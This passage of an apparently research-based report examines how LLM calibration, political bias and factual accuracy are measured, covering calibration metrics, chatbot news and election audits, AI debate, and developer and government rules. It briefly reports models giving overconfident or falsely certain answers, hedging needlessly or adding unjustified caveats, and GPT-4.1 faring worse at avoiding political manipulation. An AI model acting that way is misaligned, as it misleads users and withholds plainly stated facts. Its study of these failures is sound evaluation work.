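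Two common measures are the Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE), and Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, use both. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

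For ECE, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence. They take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin $B_m$, and weight it by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model gives five answers with 90% confidence and five with 60%, and gets four right in each group.

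| Confidence | Right | Squared errors, added up | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 4 of 5 | 4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² = 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 4 of 5 | 4 × 0.4² + 1 × 0.6² = 1.00 | 0.20 |

The Brier score is 1.85 / 10 = 0.185, and the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. The model is overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, so its average confidence (75%) is close to its accuracy (80%). ECE reflects the size of both errors but not their direction. To show direction, researchers also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy, here −5 points.

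The next table compares a model's answers to ten neutral questions with three ways it might handle ten charged ones. Within each row, the model states the same confidence in every answer.

| | Confidence | Right | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 90% | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Charged: less accurate, still calibrated | 60% | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Charged: just as accurate, too cautious | 60% | 9 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
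| Charged: less accurate, too confident | 90% | 6 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

A model can therefore lose a third of its accuracy on charged questions and stay perfectly calibrated, or keep all its accuracy and hedge far too much. The Brier score ranks the calibrated model below the overcautious one because it also penalizes wrong answers that the model warned about. If a model states the same confidence $f$ for a group of answers and gets a share $p$ of them right, the score is

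$$\text{BS} = (f - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

Only the first term measures miscalibration, so a worse Brier score on charged questions could come entirely from lower accuracy.

Chance variation in the share of right answers in each bin also raises ECE, especially in small samples, and contested sets tend to be small. Lee and colleagues had 1,056 contested findings and 9,434 uncontested ones. A perfectly calibrated model whose answers were spread evenly over ten bins from 0 to 100% would have an ECE of about 0.03 on the contested set and 0.01 on the uncontested set.

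Real models can also become more accurate while their calibration gets worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of six open models on a general knowledge test. For Qwen3 4B, tuning and the chat format together raised accuracy from 67.7% to 73.0% but raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.04 to 0.24.

### The hard-easy effect

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate, but whether they were overconfident or underconfident depended on how hard the questions were. GPT-4o got 96.9% of the science trivia right and was 92.0% confident. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, it got 36.1% right but was 85.6% confident.

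Psychologists have long seen the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise without vanity or any other motive if confidence responds only weakly to difficulty. For example, a model's stated confidence might be about 80% on every question, which is too low for questions it gets right 95% of the time and too high for those it gets right half the time.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval that keeps the type of question fixed, because trivia and logic puzzles differ in more than difficulty. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model then guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true chance. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for the 1-year window, where the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year window, where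 the true chance was 92.0%.

The hard-easy effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models. When a question became 10 points harder, overconfidence rose by 1.7 points in these models and by 7.3 points in the six chat models. Memory may partly explain this difference, since another model detected strong signs of recall from the official tables in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect remained in answers without such signs.

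Contested questions that are harder will therefore look worse calibrated even if politics plays no part. If difficulty explained the closed models' entire 13.7-point gap in Lee and colleagues' test, and overconfidence rose with difficulty on economics questions as it does on LifeEval, overconfidence on the contested findings would be about 2 points higher for a reasoning model and 10 points higher for a chat model. These estimates probably aren't exact, but a difference of this size would be little evidence of a political effect.

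The same effect could also be mistaken for political caution. Questions about settled science are easy for current models, so a model may be underconfident about human-caused climate change for the same reason it is underconfident about science trivia.

### A matched test

No study appears to have measured models' stated confidence on matched neutral and politically charged questions. It is therefore unknown whether political charge makes models overconfident or underconfident, and general calibration results like those above can't settle the question.

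A suitable test would use pairs of questions with the same data, answer options and correct answer, differing only in how politically charged the label is. The models would have to rate both versions as equally plausible before being given the data, as with the tetanus and Covid-19 vaccines suggested earlier. Researchers could add noise to the data in steps, much as LifeEval narrows its window, and compare overconfidence on the neutral and charged versions where accuracy is the same.

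Yang's throat cancer experiment comes closest. Every run ended with a confidence score, but the main results cover only the agents' conclusions, estimates and methods. The answers alone still put a lower limit on overconfidence. When a harmful exposure was labelled a vaccine, GLM-5.2 was right in only 12% of runs. An agent that picks whichever of two answers it thinks likelier must be at least 50% confident in it, so if GLM-5.2 did this, it was overconfident by at least 38 percentage points. With the alcohol label, it was right every time, so it couldn't be overconfident.

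That comparison is lopsided, however, because every dataset in it contained a real harm, and a prior against vaccine harm favors the wrong answer on such datasets. With equal numbers of datasets with and without a harm, GLM-5.2 would have been right in 47% of vaccine runs and 63% of alcohol runs, and the minimum overconfidence for vaccines would be only 3 points. Calibration depends on how often the model's prior is right on the chosen questions, so a matched test has to use questions on which the prior is right equally often under both labels.

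A model's stated confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares requests that differ only in wording or scale, such as 0 to 1 or 0 to 10, and reports that larger models' confidence varies less across them.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. The average gap was 16 to 27 points, depending on the measure of confidence. A comparison of politically charged and neutral versions of a question would therefore need to ask for confidence in the same words and at the same point in the conversation.

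Even then, a stated percentage may reflect learned rhetoric rather than internal uncertainty, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns. A model could have learned to sound cautious about abortion or immigration while giving the same answer every time. Asking each question repeatedly would help reveal this, since a model that gives 60% confidence but never changes its answer is probably less unsure than it sounds.

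Other studies record models' confidence on political material but include no neutral counterparts. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) measures calibration on tasks such as picking the more negative of two Senate campaign advertisements, where the correct answer comes from human ratings of the texts. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, the fact-checking company Lenz and academic partners asked five models to judge 1,000 claims submitted by users and to give their confidence. Differences between topics in such a collection could easily come from how difficult the claims are.

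### Certainty in answers about elections

Most users see a model's confidence in phrases such as "the party clearly supports" or "it appears that", never as a percentage. Converting these phrases to percentages takes some guesswork. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, for instance, counted "somewhat high" confidence as 67% and "high" as 83%. *Polistemics* avoids the conversion by controlling the evidence and checking whether the wording of the reply fits that evidence.

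The benchmark uses 485 party positions from official voting advice tools for the 2025 German and Dutch elections. Qwen3.6 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each received a passage about a party's position and had to identify that position. In five other versions, the researchers removed the passage, made it vague, added a contradictory one, surrounded it with irrelevant passages, or replaced it with an opposing party's position.

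In one example, the clear passage says that the CDU/CSU supports military aid to Ukraine, so a reply that the party "may be leaning towards" aid would show false uncertainty. The vague passage says only that peace in Europe is a top strategic priority and that every decision must serve a stable order, so a reply that the party supports aid would show false certainty.

Three smaller models scored each reply on faithfulness to the passage, impartiality and calibration, which here means expressing as much certainty as the passage allows. The table gives the average scores for the German questions.

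| Evidence | What a calibrated reply does | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | Commits to a position without hedging | 97% |
| Missing | Says so and doesn't answer from memory | 86% |
| Vague | Hedges and points out the vagueness | 85% |
| Contradictory | Hedges and points out the conflict | 80% |

The scores aren't fully comparable, because the score for missing evidence covers only calibration, while the others average faithfulness, calibration and impartiality. Impartiality was close to perfect, so faithfulness and calibration must have averaged only about 78% when the evidence was vague.

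False certainty was a bigger problem than needless hedging. With clear evidence, the overall score was 97%, so calibration was at least 91%, which leaves little room for needless hedging. With vague evidence, only 61% of replies pointed out the limits of the passage. With contradictory evidence in German, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often just adopted whichever position came first. Scores were higher in Dutch, but the models still had the most difficulty with vague and contradictory evidence.

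The scoring for missing evidence is debatable. GPT-5.4 declined to answer every time and scored 100%. Claude scored 83% and Qwen 74%, losing points mostly because they said the evidence was missing and then answered from memory. But the prompt hadn't forbidden outside knowledge, and 93% of Claude's answers from memory and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position. A voter might well prefer a warning followed by an answer that is right 93% of the time. The researchers worry that parties change their positions after a model's training ends, so its memory could be out of date.

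The questions that hid party names can be compared with matched versions that showed them. With vague evidence, hiding the name slightly improved faithfulness and calibration for most parties, which suggests that models read a party's familiar positions into passages that didn't state them. For the BSW, a German party founded in 2024, hiding the name made GPT-5.4 and Qwen perform worse. Both versions of each question were political, so the comparison tests the effect of a party's name, not of political charge in general.

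No humans checked the judges' verdicts, although the three judges agreed unanimously on 92.5% of the calibration questions. *Jagged Judges* (2026) found that repeating the request or making trivial changes altered 2–9% of nine models' verdicts across a range of grading tasks. When researchers repeatedly told the models that other reviewers disagreed, 54% of their yes-or-no verdicts on hedging in political answers changed. The judges in *Polistemics* faced no such pressure, so the 2–9% range is more relevant to them, but the 54% figure suggests that many verdicts on hedging are close calls.

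### Facts with more than one answer

In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu tested whether four models acknowledged real-world disputes over facts. They used 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database of facts that volunteers edit. None of the models acknowledged the disputes reliably, and reasoning mode hurt more than it helped.

This seems to conflict with Michael and colleagues' finding that reasoning models were better calibrated, but they compared different models and measured confidence in a single answer. Reasoning may help a model choose one answer and judge how likely it is to be correct, while also leading it to leave out alternatives that the user should hear about.

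Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, got a much more favourable result on 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. Only 4.6% of 75,896 answers from eleven models presented one claimant as the settled answer. Roughly four in five questions made this easier to avoid by naming two rivals, as in "Who invented the radio, Popov or Marconi?" The rate was 11.2% when the question named nobody and 3.1% when it named two rivals.

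How well known a dispute is probably matters as well. Models almost always mentioned the famous disputes over radio and calculus, but 23.6% of answers about insulin named a single discoverer. Wikidata covers many far more obscure subjects, and a model can't mention a dispute that was missing from its training data. The language of the question also affects the answer. Models mentioned Alexander Popov in 85% of Russian answers about the invention of radio, but in only 48% of answers in other languages.

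Neither study shows whether politics makes models more or less willing to acknowledge a dispute. Testing that would require a comparison with equally well-known disputes that aren't political. *Blind Men and the Elephant*, a benchmark of facts on which sources differ, includes some possible examples, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. Studies of needless hedging also need a nonpolitical baseline. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) turned exam questions into false statements, such as the claim that Beijing is the capital of Japan, and found that models often responded ambiguously even to errors like these.

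### Accurate caveats and false balance

A caveat is a factual claim, so it can be right or wrong. For example, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) notes that Wikidata lists Loaita Cay, a small island in the South China Sea, under Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it. If a user asks which country the island belongs to, a reply with the caveat that all three countries claim it is more accurate than "Vietnam" alone.

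Suppose a user asks whether childhood vaccines cause autism, and the model replies that some studies have found a link, others have not, and the question remains open. This is false balance, because it treats disagreement among the public as disagreement in the evidence. Large studies have repeatedly found no link, and the best-known paper that suggested one was retracted. The model could accurately say that many parents still worry about a link, because that is a claim about parents.

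The Brier score, where lower is better, gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost by hedging. A reply that treats a claim as a toss-up scores 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. A reply with 99% confidence scores almost 0 if it is right and 0.98 if it is wrong. Hedging therefore scores better only if confident replies would be wrong more than about a quarter of the time. On a question like whether vaccines cause autism, a model that knows the research should be wrong far less often than that.

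The minimum wage falls between these cases. Economists disagree about its effect on jobs, so the caveat is accurate, but a useful reply would also give the range of their estimates.

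## Audits of chatbots and the choice of answer key

Audits test chatbots on the kinds of questions that voters and news readers ask, and the results vary widely. In one audit, the best chatbots correctly answered about 95% of questions on the day's news. In another, more than a third of answers about elections contained a factual error. When researchers asked 15 models to rate political claims, most of the models agreed with professional fact-checkers on fewer than one claim in three. The auditors asked different questions, counted errors differently and took their answer keys from different sources.

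### Predicting PolitiFact's ratings

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates political claims as True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False or Pants on Fire. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to predict these ratings for 6,137 claims from 2007 to 2024. They gave each model the claim and the name of whoever made it, and also allowed "not enough information" as an answer.

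The main score is macro F1. For each rating, precision $P$ is the share of the model's uses of that rating that match PolitiFact's, and recall $R$ is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model reproduces. F1 combines the two, and macro F1 is the average over the six ratings:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \qquad\qquad \text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} F_{1,k}$$

A model that rated every claim False would be right 31% of the time, because PolitiFact rated 1,931 of the claims False. Its F1 would be 0.48 for False and 0 for each of the other five ratings, giving a macro F1 of 0.08. GPT-4o was right 27% of the time but had a macro F1 of 0.26, because its correct answers were spread across the ratings.

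| Macro F1 | Claim only | With six PolitiFact summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Reasoning raised the score by only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal but not Google's, which hardly ever cited a source.

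The low scores in the first column measure factual knowledge less well than they seem to. Former vice president Mike Pence claimed that American abortion law was closer to China's and North Korea's than to that of Western nations in Europe, and PolitiFact rated this Mostly False. A model could know the abortion laws of all these countries and still choose Half True, because the choice between the two ratings depends mainly on how much weight the rater gives to missing context. Macro F1 penalises that choice as much as a rating of True. DeVerna and colleagues mention an earlier study in which GPT-3 got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when the researchers reduced the ratings to true and false.

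The high scores in the second column have a different problem, which is that the model could copy the answer. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and in 98% of cases the six summaries included the one for the claim in question. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* presents the rise from 0.27 to 0.90 as the benefit of good evidence, but the verdicts alone could account for most of it. Repeating the test without the verdicts would show how well models judge the evidence itself. The web search results have a milder version of this problem, because GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article in 46% of its answers.

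DeVerna and colleagues don't break their results down by party, although someone could, because their data include the person or page behind each claim. They also didn't test a comparable set of nonpolitical claims, so their scores can't show whether models do worse on politics than on other subjects.

### NewsBench and the 90% figure

In May 2026 the startup Forum AI published NewsBench, an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that the company gave the four chatbots 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health and other subjects. AI judges assessed the answers for accuracy, neutrality and quality of sources. About 30% of answers contained at least one factual error. On election questions, the figure was nearly 36% overall and nearly 52% for Grok, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing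 ahead of US midterms* (2026).

Forum AI's headline figure is much higher, with 90% of election answers failing on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. If the judges found factual errors in 36% of answers, another 54% failed only because of their political lean or sources. Claude, for example, cited the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* when asked what form of government the United States has. The source is odd, but the answer could still be right.

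The factual errors also vary a lot in seriousness. Gemini gave 65–67% as the 2026 increase in Affordable Care Act health insurance premiums in Arkansas, when the approved average was about 22%. Other errors were share prices that were off by a few dollars.

Forum AI has a commercial interest in the results because it benefits if chatbots appear to need its evaluations. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that the company charges a monthly fee for evaluations and supplies training data to AI companies. Its investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, which makes a rival chatbot, and some of its experts are paid or hold equity. These interests are a good reason for outsiders to check the data, though they don't make the 36% figure wrong. Anthropic has said it would welcome the chance to do so.

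Besides the general problems with AI judges, Forum AI's judges may not be precise enough to measure small error rates. They agreed with its experts' consensus 86% of the time, and the remaining 14% is larger than ChatGPT's entire error rate of about 9%.

The difference between 36% on elections and 30% overall may have more to do with how many exact and fast-changing figures an answer needs than with politics. Forum AI also calls finance and markets a weak spot, though share prices are not a particularly partisan subject. Claude's answers on finance and markets contained errors 43% of the time, compared with 41% overall.

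### Same-day questions from the BBC

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found that chatbots performed much better. Over 14 days in February 2026, they had Gemini 3 Flash write 2,100 multiple-choice questions from each day's BBC articles in six languages. One question asked which city had hosted the second round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. Six models with web search answered the questions on the same day, and four got more than 90% right.

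The multiple-choice format raised the models' scores. In a one-day check, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70% when the models had to write their own answers. Search raised scores even more. Without it, the models got only 51–61% of the American and Canadian questions right, so the test largely measures whether a model can find the right report.

Two kinds of scoring decision explain much of the contrast with NewsBench. Suzgun and colleagues graded one fact per question, while Forum AI counted a whole answer as inaccurate if anything in it was wrong. Suppose each statement a chatbot makes has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that an answer with $n$ statements contains an error is

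$$1 - 0.98^n$$

If each statement has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that an answer contains at least one error is 2% for one statement, 10% for five and 33% for twenty. A chatbot that writes longer answers will therefore look less accurate on NewsBench even if each statement is just as reliable. If its election answers were longer than its other answers, it would also look less accurate on elections than on other topics.

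The two tests even rank the chatbots differently.

| | NewsBench: answers without a factual error | BBC questions: right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 91% | 85.0% (GPT-5) |
| Gemini | 75% | 95.6% (3 Flash), 93.7% (3 Pro) |
| Claude | 59% | 90.4% (4.5 Sonnet) |
| Grok | 57% | 95.0% (Grok 4) |

ChatGPT comes first and Grok last in one column, while in the other ChatGPT comes last and Grok is close to the top. Different model versions may explain some of this, since NewsBench included GPT-5.5. But a user who wants to know which chatbot gets the news right would draw opposite conclusions from the two tests.

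The BBC test also has disputed answers. One question was about American tariff revenue in the previous year. The figure in the BBC article was $240 billion, but Gemini 3 Pro found reports of $320 billion and chose that figure. Suzgun and colleagues counted this as an error because the answer key came from the article, though the reports may have measured revenue differently.

This test has no separate accuracy figures for political and nonpolitical questions, so it doesn't measure the gap between them either. Models did worse on local, transport and education stories, which suggests that a lack of online coverage affects accuracy more than how politically charged a story is.

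In a second experiment, the researchers altered a detail in each question so that it rested on a false premise, and four models' accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. One altered question attributed a figure about Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, to the wrong organisation. Another confused the survivors of an avalanche with its victims. Sorting such questions by subject would show whether models miss political falsehoods more often than other falsehoods, which the tests with German party positions couldn't do.

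### Voting rules and election myths

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested both practical and politically charged questions about elections in ten American states. For the practical questions, such as how to register or vote by mail, they wrote the answer key from the websites of state and local election authorities. In English, 29% of answers fell short, but more than half of those were correct and merely incomplete. Only 12% of all answers were outdated or inaccurate.

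The charged questions repeated false or misleading claims about matters such as noncitizen voting and rigged machines. No model endorsed these claims more than 4% of the time, although Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous answers to 22% of the questions and Gemini to 18%. These results do not show that models are more accurate on the charged questions than on the practical ones, because the researchers used separate scales and a reply could refute a myth while getting a detail wrong. Rules that differ by state and change between elections are also harder to look up than rebuttals of well-known myths.

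Even tests of false claims can produce very different figures. NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time when asked about controversial news. Those claims came from recent news and may have fewer rebuttals online than election myths that have circulated for years. The chatbots were also about a year older.

### Whether the key leans

Critics argue that fact-checkers and academic experts lean left, so an answer key based on their judgements will reward left-leaning answers. Data from DeVerna and colleagues offer some support for this suspicion. On a scale from −1 (only Democrats share a website's links) to +1 (only Republicans do), PolitiFact scores −0.3, and the other sources that OpenAI's search models cited also lean left. But the scale doesn't measure whether a site's verdicts are right, and nearly all the cited sources rated highly for reliability.

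A fact-checker could also rate every claim correctly and still give a lopsided picture. If it checks one party's most doubtful statements and a more ordinary sample of the other's, the first party will appear less truthful. A model that reproduces all of these correct ratings would then seem biased to some readers.

Defenders reply that facts needn't divide evenly between political camps. The philosopher Thilo Hagendorff, quoted in Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance*, goes further, arguing that honest and harmless AI systems must lean left. His argument relies partly on values such as fairness and harm prevention, which don't determine whether a factual answer is right. But the defenders are right that facts needn't split evenly. Lee and colleagues' contested findings, for example, fit the pro-government camp more often than the pro-market one, and forcing an even split would mean dropping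 correct answers or adding wrong ones. Still, an uneven split isn't evidence that an answer key is fair, because a biased key would be uneven too.

The dispute over the answer key affects the measured political lean of a model's errors more than the size of its accuracy gap. Suppose a model gets 85% of neutral questions and 70% of contested ones right, a gap of 15 points, and critics dispute the key on 8% of the contested questions. Changing those answers could move accuracy on the contested questions by at most 8 points, so the gap would stay between 7 and 23 points. If both sides accept the other 92% of the key, they should agree that a gap exists, even if they disagree about which political side the errors favor.

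### Official statistics, mixed panels and advance agreement

Using official statistics as the answer key avoids relying on fact-checkers. Issues & Insights describes a test in which Just Facts, an American research group sympathetic to the critics, asked four paid chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions. Some questions targeted falsehoods common on the left, such as exaggerated estimates of child hunger, and others targeted falsehoods common on the right. Most of the correct answers came from government data.

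| Right answers | Falsehoods from the left | Falsehoods from the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 75% | 94% |
| Gemini | 76% | 91% |
| Claude | 81% | 91% |
| Grok | 84% | 73% |

Only ChatGPT's difference was statistically significant. The percentages and the reported total of 74 wrong answers imply that 67 questions targeted the left and 33 the right. This imbalance affects the overall scores. ChatGPT got 19 questions wrong and Grok 20, but if both kinds of question had counted equally, their error rates would have been about 16% and 22%.

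Even when an answer key uses official data, its author has to choose which figure to ask about. One question was whether government funding per college student had risen since 2000. Just Facts counts federal money, which makes "increased" correct, and says that Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders reached the opposite conclusion by counting only state and local money. A question about state funding would have had a different answer, also from official data.

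Another question asked whether the death rate in the main Covid-19 vaccine trials was higher among people who took the vaccine or the placebo. The answer key gives "about the same", because so few people died that the difference was not statistically significant. Claude answered "vaccine", and the recorded death rate was 13% higher in that group. The question should have specified whether "higher" referred to the recorded rates or to what they show about the vaccine's effect, because Claude's answer is wrong only under the second reading.

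Bipartisan panels are another safeguard. Forum AI's experts include Larry Summers, a former Democratic Treasury secretary, and Kevin McCarthy, a former Republican Speaker of the House. The company says in *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* that its judges capture the "central tendency" of expert opinion. This works when the experts broadly agree, but when they split along party lines, the middle of their opinions can be wrong and the answer key may contain false balance.

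A panel would be more useful if auditors published its votes by party and reported accuracy separately on the questions where both sides agreed. Poor results on those questions would be hard to blame on the panel's politics. But the agreed questions may exclude some of the most contested ones.

Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) evaluated chatbots in 15 countries in *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*. As a safeguard, one group of experts wrote reference texts on subjects such as caste in India and the dictatorship in Argentina, and another group scored the chatbots. The scorers rated factual accuracy separately from neutrality and balance, so an answer could be one-sided without counting as false. Dragomir and colleagues acknowledge that different scorers might still reach different results, especially on neutrality and balance.

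Fixing the questions in advance prevents auditors from dropping inconvenient ones later. Just Facts did this in a written plan, which it revised after comments from three reviewers before querying any chatbot. But a plan doesn't prevent one side from choosing most of the questions, as the split of 67 to 33 shows. In a stronger design, each camp would propose the same number of questions, and both would approve the wording, data source and measure before any model answered. None of these audits reports doing this.

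### Debate between AI advisers

Two camps that agree on which questions to ask can still disagree about the evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether a debate between AI models helps people judge such evidence. They used 121 claims about COVID-19, with answers based on scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less effectively than surgical masks.

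The participants were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, with sources, and the participant could question them. In others, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random, so it argued for the correct answer about half the time.

| Right answers | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
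| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

People with mainstream views and sceptics both improved by about 7 points after a debate. Rahman and colleagues emphasise a larger benefit of 15.2 points for people with mainstream views, but that figure compares their final accuracy after a debate with their final accuracy after hearing from a single adviser. It is large mainly because the single adviser misled them so often. The corresponding figure for sceptics was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

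The sceptics were initially only slightly less accurate. A person's general view of the pandemic is apparently a poor predictor of how well they judge a specific claim about masks or vaccines, which is mildly encouraging for mixed panels.

Debate also improved calibration. The participants' Brier score was 0.231 after debates but 0.335 after sessions with a single adviser, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every claim a 50% probability of being true.

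The comparison is harsh on single advisers, however, because real chatbots are usually right more than half the time. The published figures imply that participants ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser defended the correct answer and 37% when it defended the wrong one. If those rates held for an adviser that was right a share $q$ of the time, it would beat debate when

$$0.84q + 0.37(1-q) > 0.70$$

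This is true when $q$ is above about 0.70, so a reasonably accurate chatbot could help people more than a debate would. Debate makes more sense when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, or when each camp distrusts the other's adviser.

When GPT-4o judged the debates, it was 69.8% accurate, about the same as the human participants. It reached 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues gave it personas based on the participants' backgrounds and beliefs and showed those personas to the debaters. Even at that rate, more than a fifth of the answers in a key based on its verdicts would be wrong. Debate could help a panel examine the arguments on a disputed question, but the panel would still need to check the sources.

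## Training models to treat facts and values differently

Governments and developers have written rules that models should answer factual questions truthfully and stay neutral on political ones. These rules are hardest to apply to contested questions, because the true answer may please only one side.

### The written rules

American federal agencies must apply such a rule to the language models they buy. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or memorandum M-26-04, implements an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. The first of the memorandum's two principles, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Under the second, ideological neutrality, developers may not intentionally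 build in "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

In theory, the two principles don't conflict, since a true statement isn't a partisan judgement, but someone has to decide which statements are true and which are partisan. Suppose an agency's chatbot states that humans have caused most of the recent global warming. One official may consider this truthful and another ideological, and the memo includes neither a list of correct answers nor a procedure for settling the dispute. The agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, so a cautious vendor may add caveats that the evidence doesn't justify. Doing so breaks the first principle but is less likely to draw complaints.

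Accuracy tests are optional under the memo. Agencies must request a usage policy, documentation about the model, user guides and a way for users to report violations. They may also request the results of bias tests, such as those using pairs of political prompts, and accuracy scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions. According to a footnote, the balance between the principles depends on the use. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for instance, truth-seeking probably matters more than neutrality. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise.

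Developers make a similar distinction between facts and values. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models. The company wants Claude to give balanced information where people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is unclear, and to stay accurate on politically sensitive subjects.

Anthropic's more specific instructions blur the line between facts and values by applying the same rule to both. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of the standing instructions that Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4.7 on its website. When a user requests an argument for a "political, ethical, policy, empirical, or other position", the model should present the best case that the position's defenders would make. It should then end with "opposing perspectives or empirical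 disputes", even if it agrees with the position.

That works well for an essay in favour of banning handguns. It also works for an essay claiming that vaccines cause autism, because the ending would correct the claim. But the instruction makes no exception for settled facts, so it also calls for an opposing view at the end of a leaflet explaining that vaccines don't cause autism, and that could create false balance.

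According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, models should describe significant views fairly but weight each one by its evidence and avoid false balance. If the evidence strongly favours one side, a properly weighted answer will look lopsided to anyone who expects equal space for both. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation and honesty as a separate value. Those two values can conflict when a user wants a one-sided text presented as a fact sheet.

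Models also don't always follow the rules their developers publish. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against those rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 did worse at avoiding political manipulation. Presenting several views evidently doesn't guarantee that a model presents them fairly. These models are now old, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) has since presented OpenAI's own test of how well its models follow its rules.

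### Reward models and truthfulness data

Developers train models to follow such rules. Anthropic, for example, has Claude write practice conversations based on the constitution and rank possible replies. Anthropic also rewards answers it considers neutral, according to The Decoder.

Many developers use a reward model, a program that reads a reply and gives it a score. It learns from pairs of replies in which one is labelled as better. If the replies $a$ and $b$ have scores $r(a)$ and $r(b)$, the usual formula for the probability that $a$ is the better one is

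$$\Pr(a \text{ is better}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

A 2-point lead corresponds to a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly, so the chatbot can pick up any accidental preference the reward model has learned.

A reward model trained on pairs of replies in which the better one is always the true one should learn to prefer truth. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether it would also learn a political preference. They used four sets of true and false statements: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to elicit falsehoods from models, and 4,000 simple statements written by other models. They trained three sizes of the Pythia model on each set, which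 gave 12 combinations.

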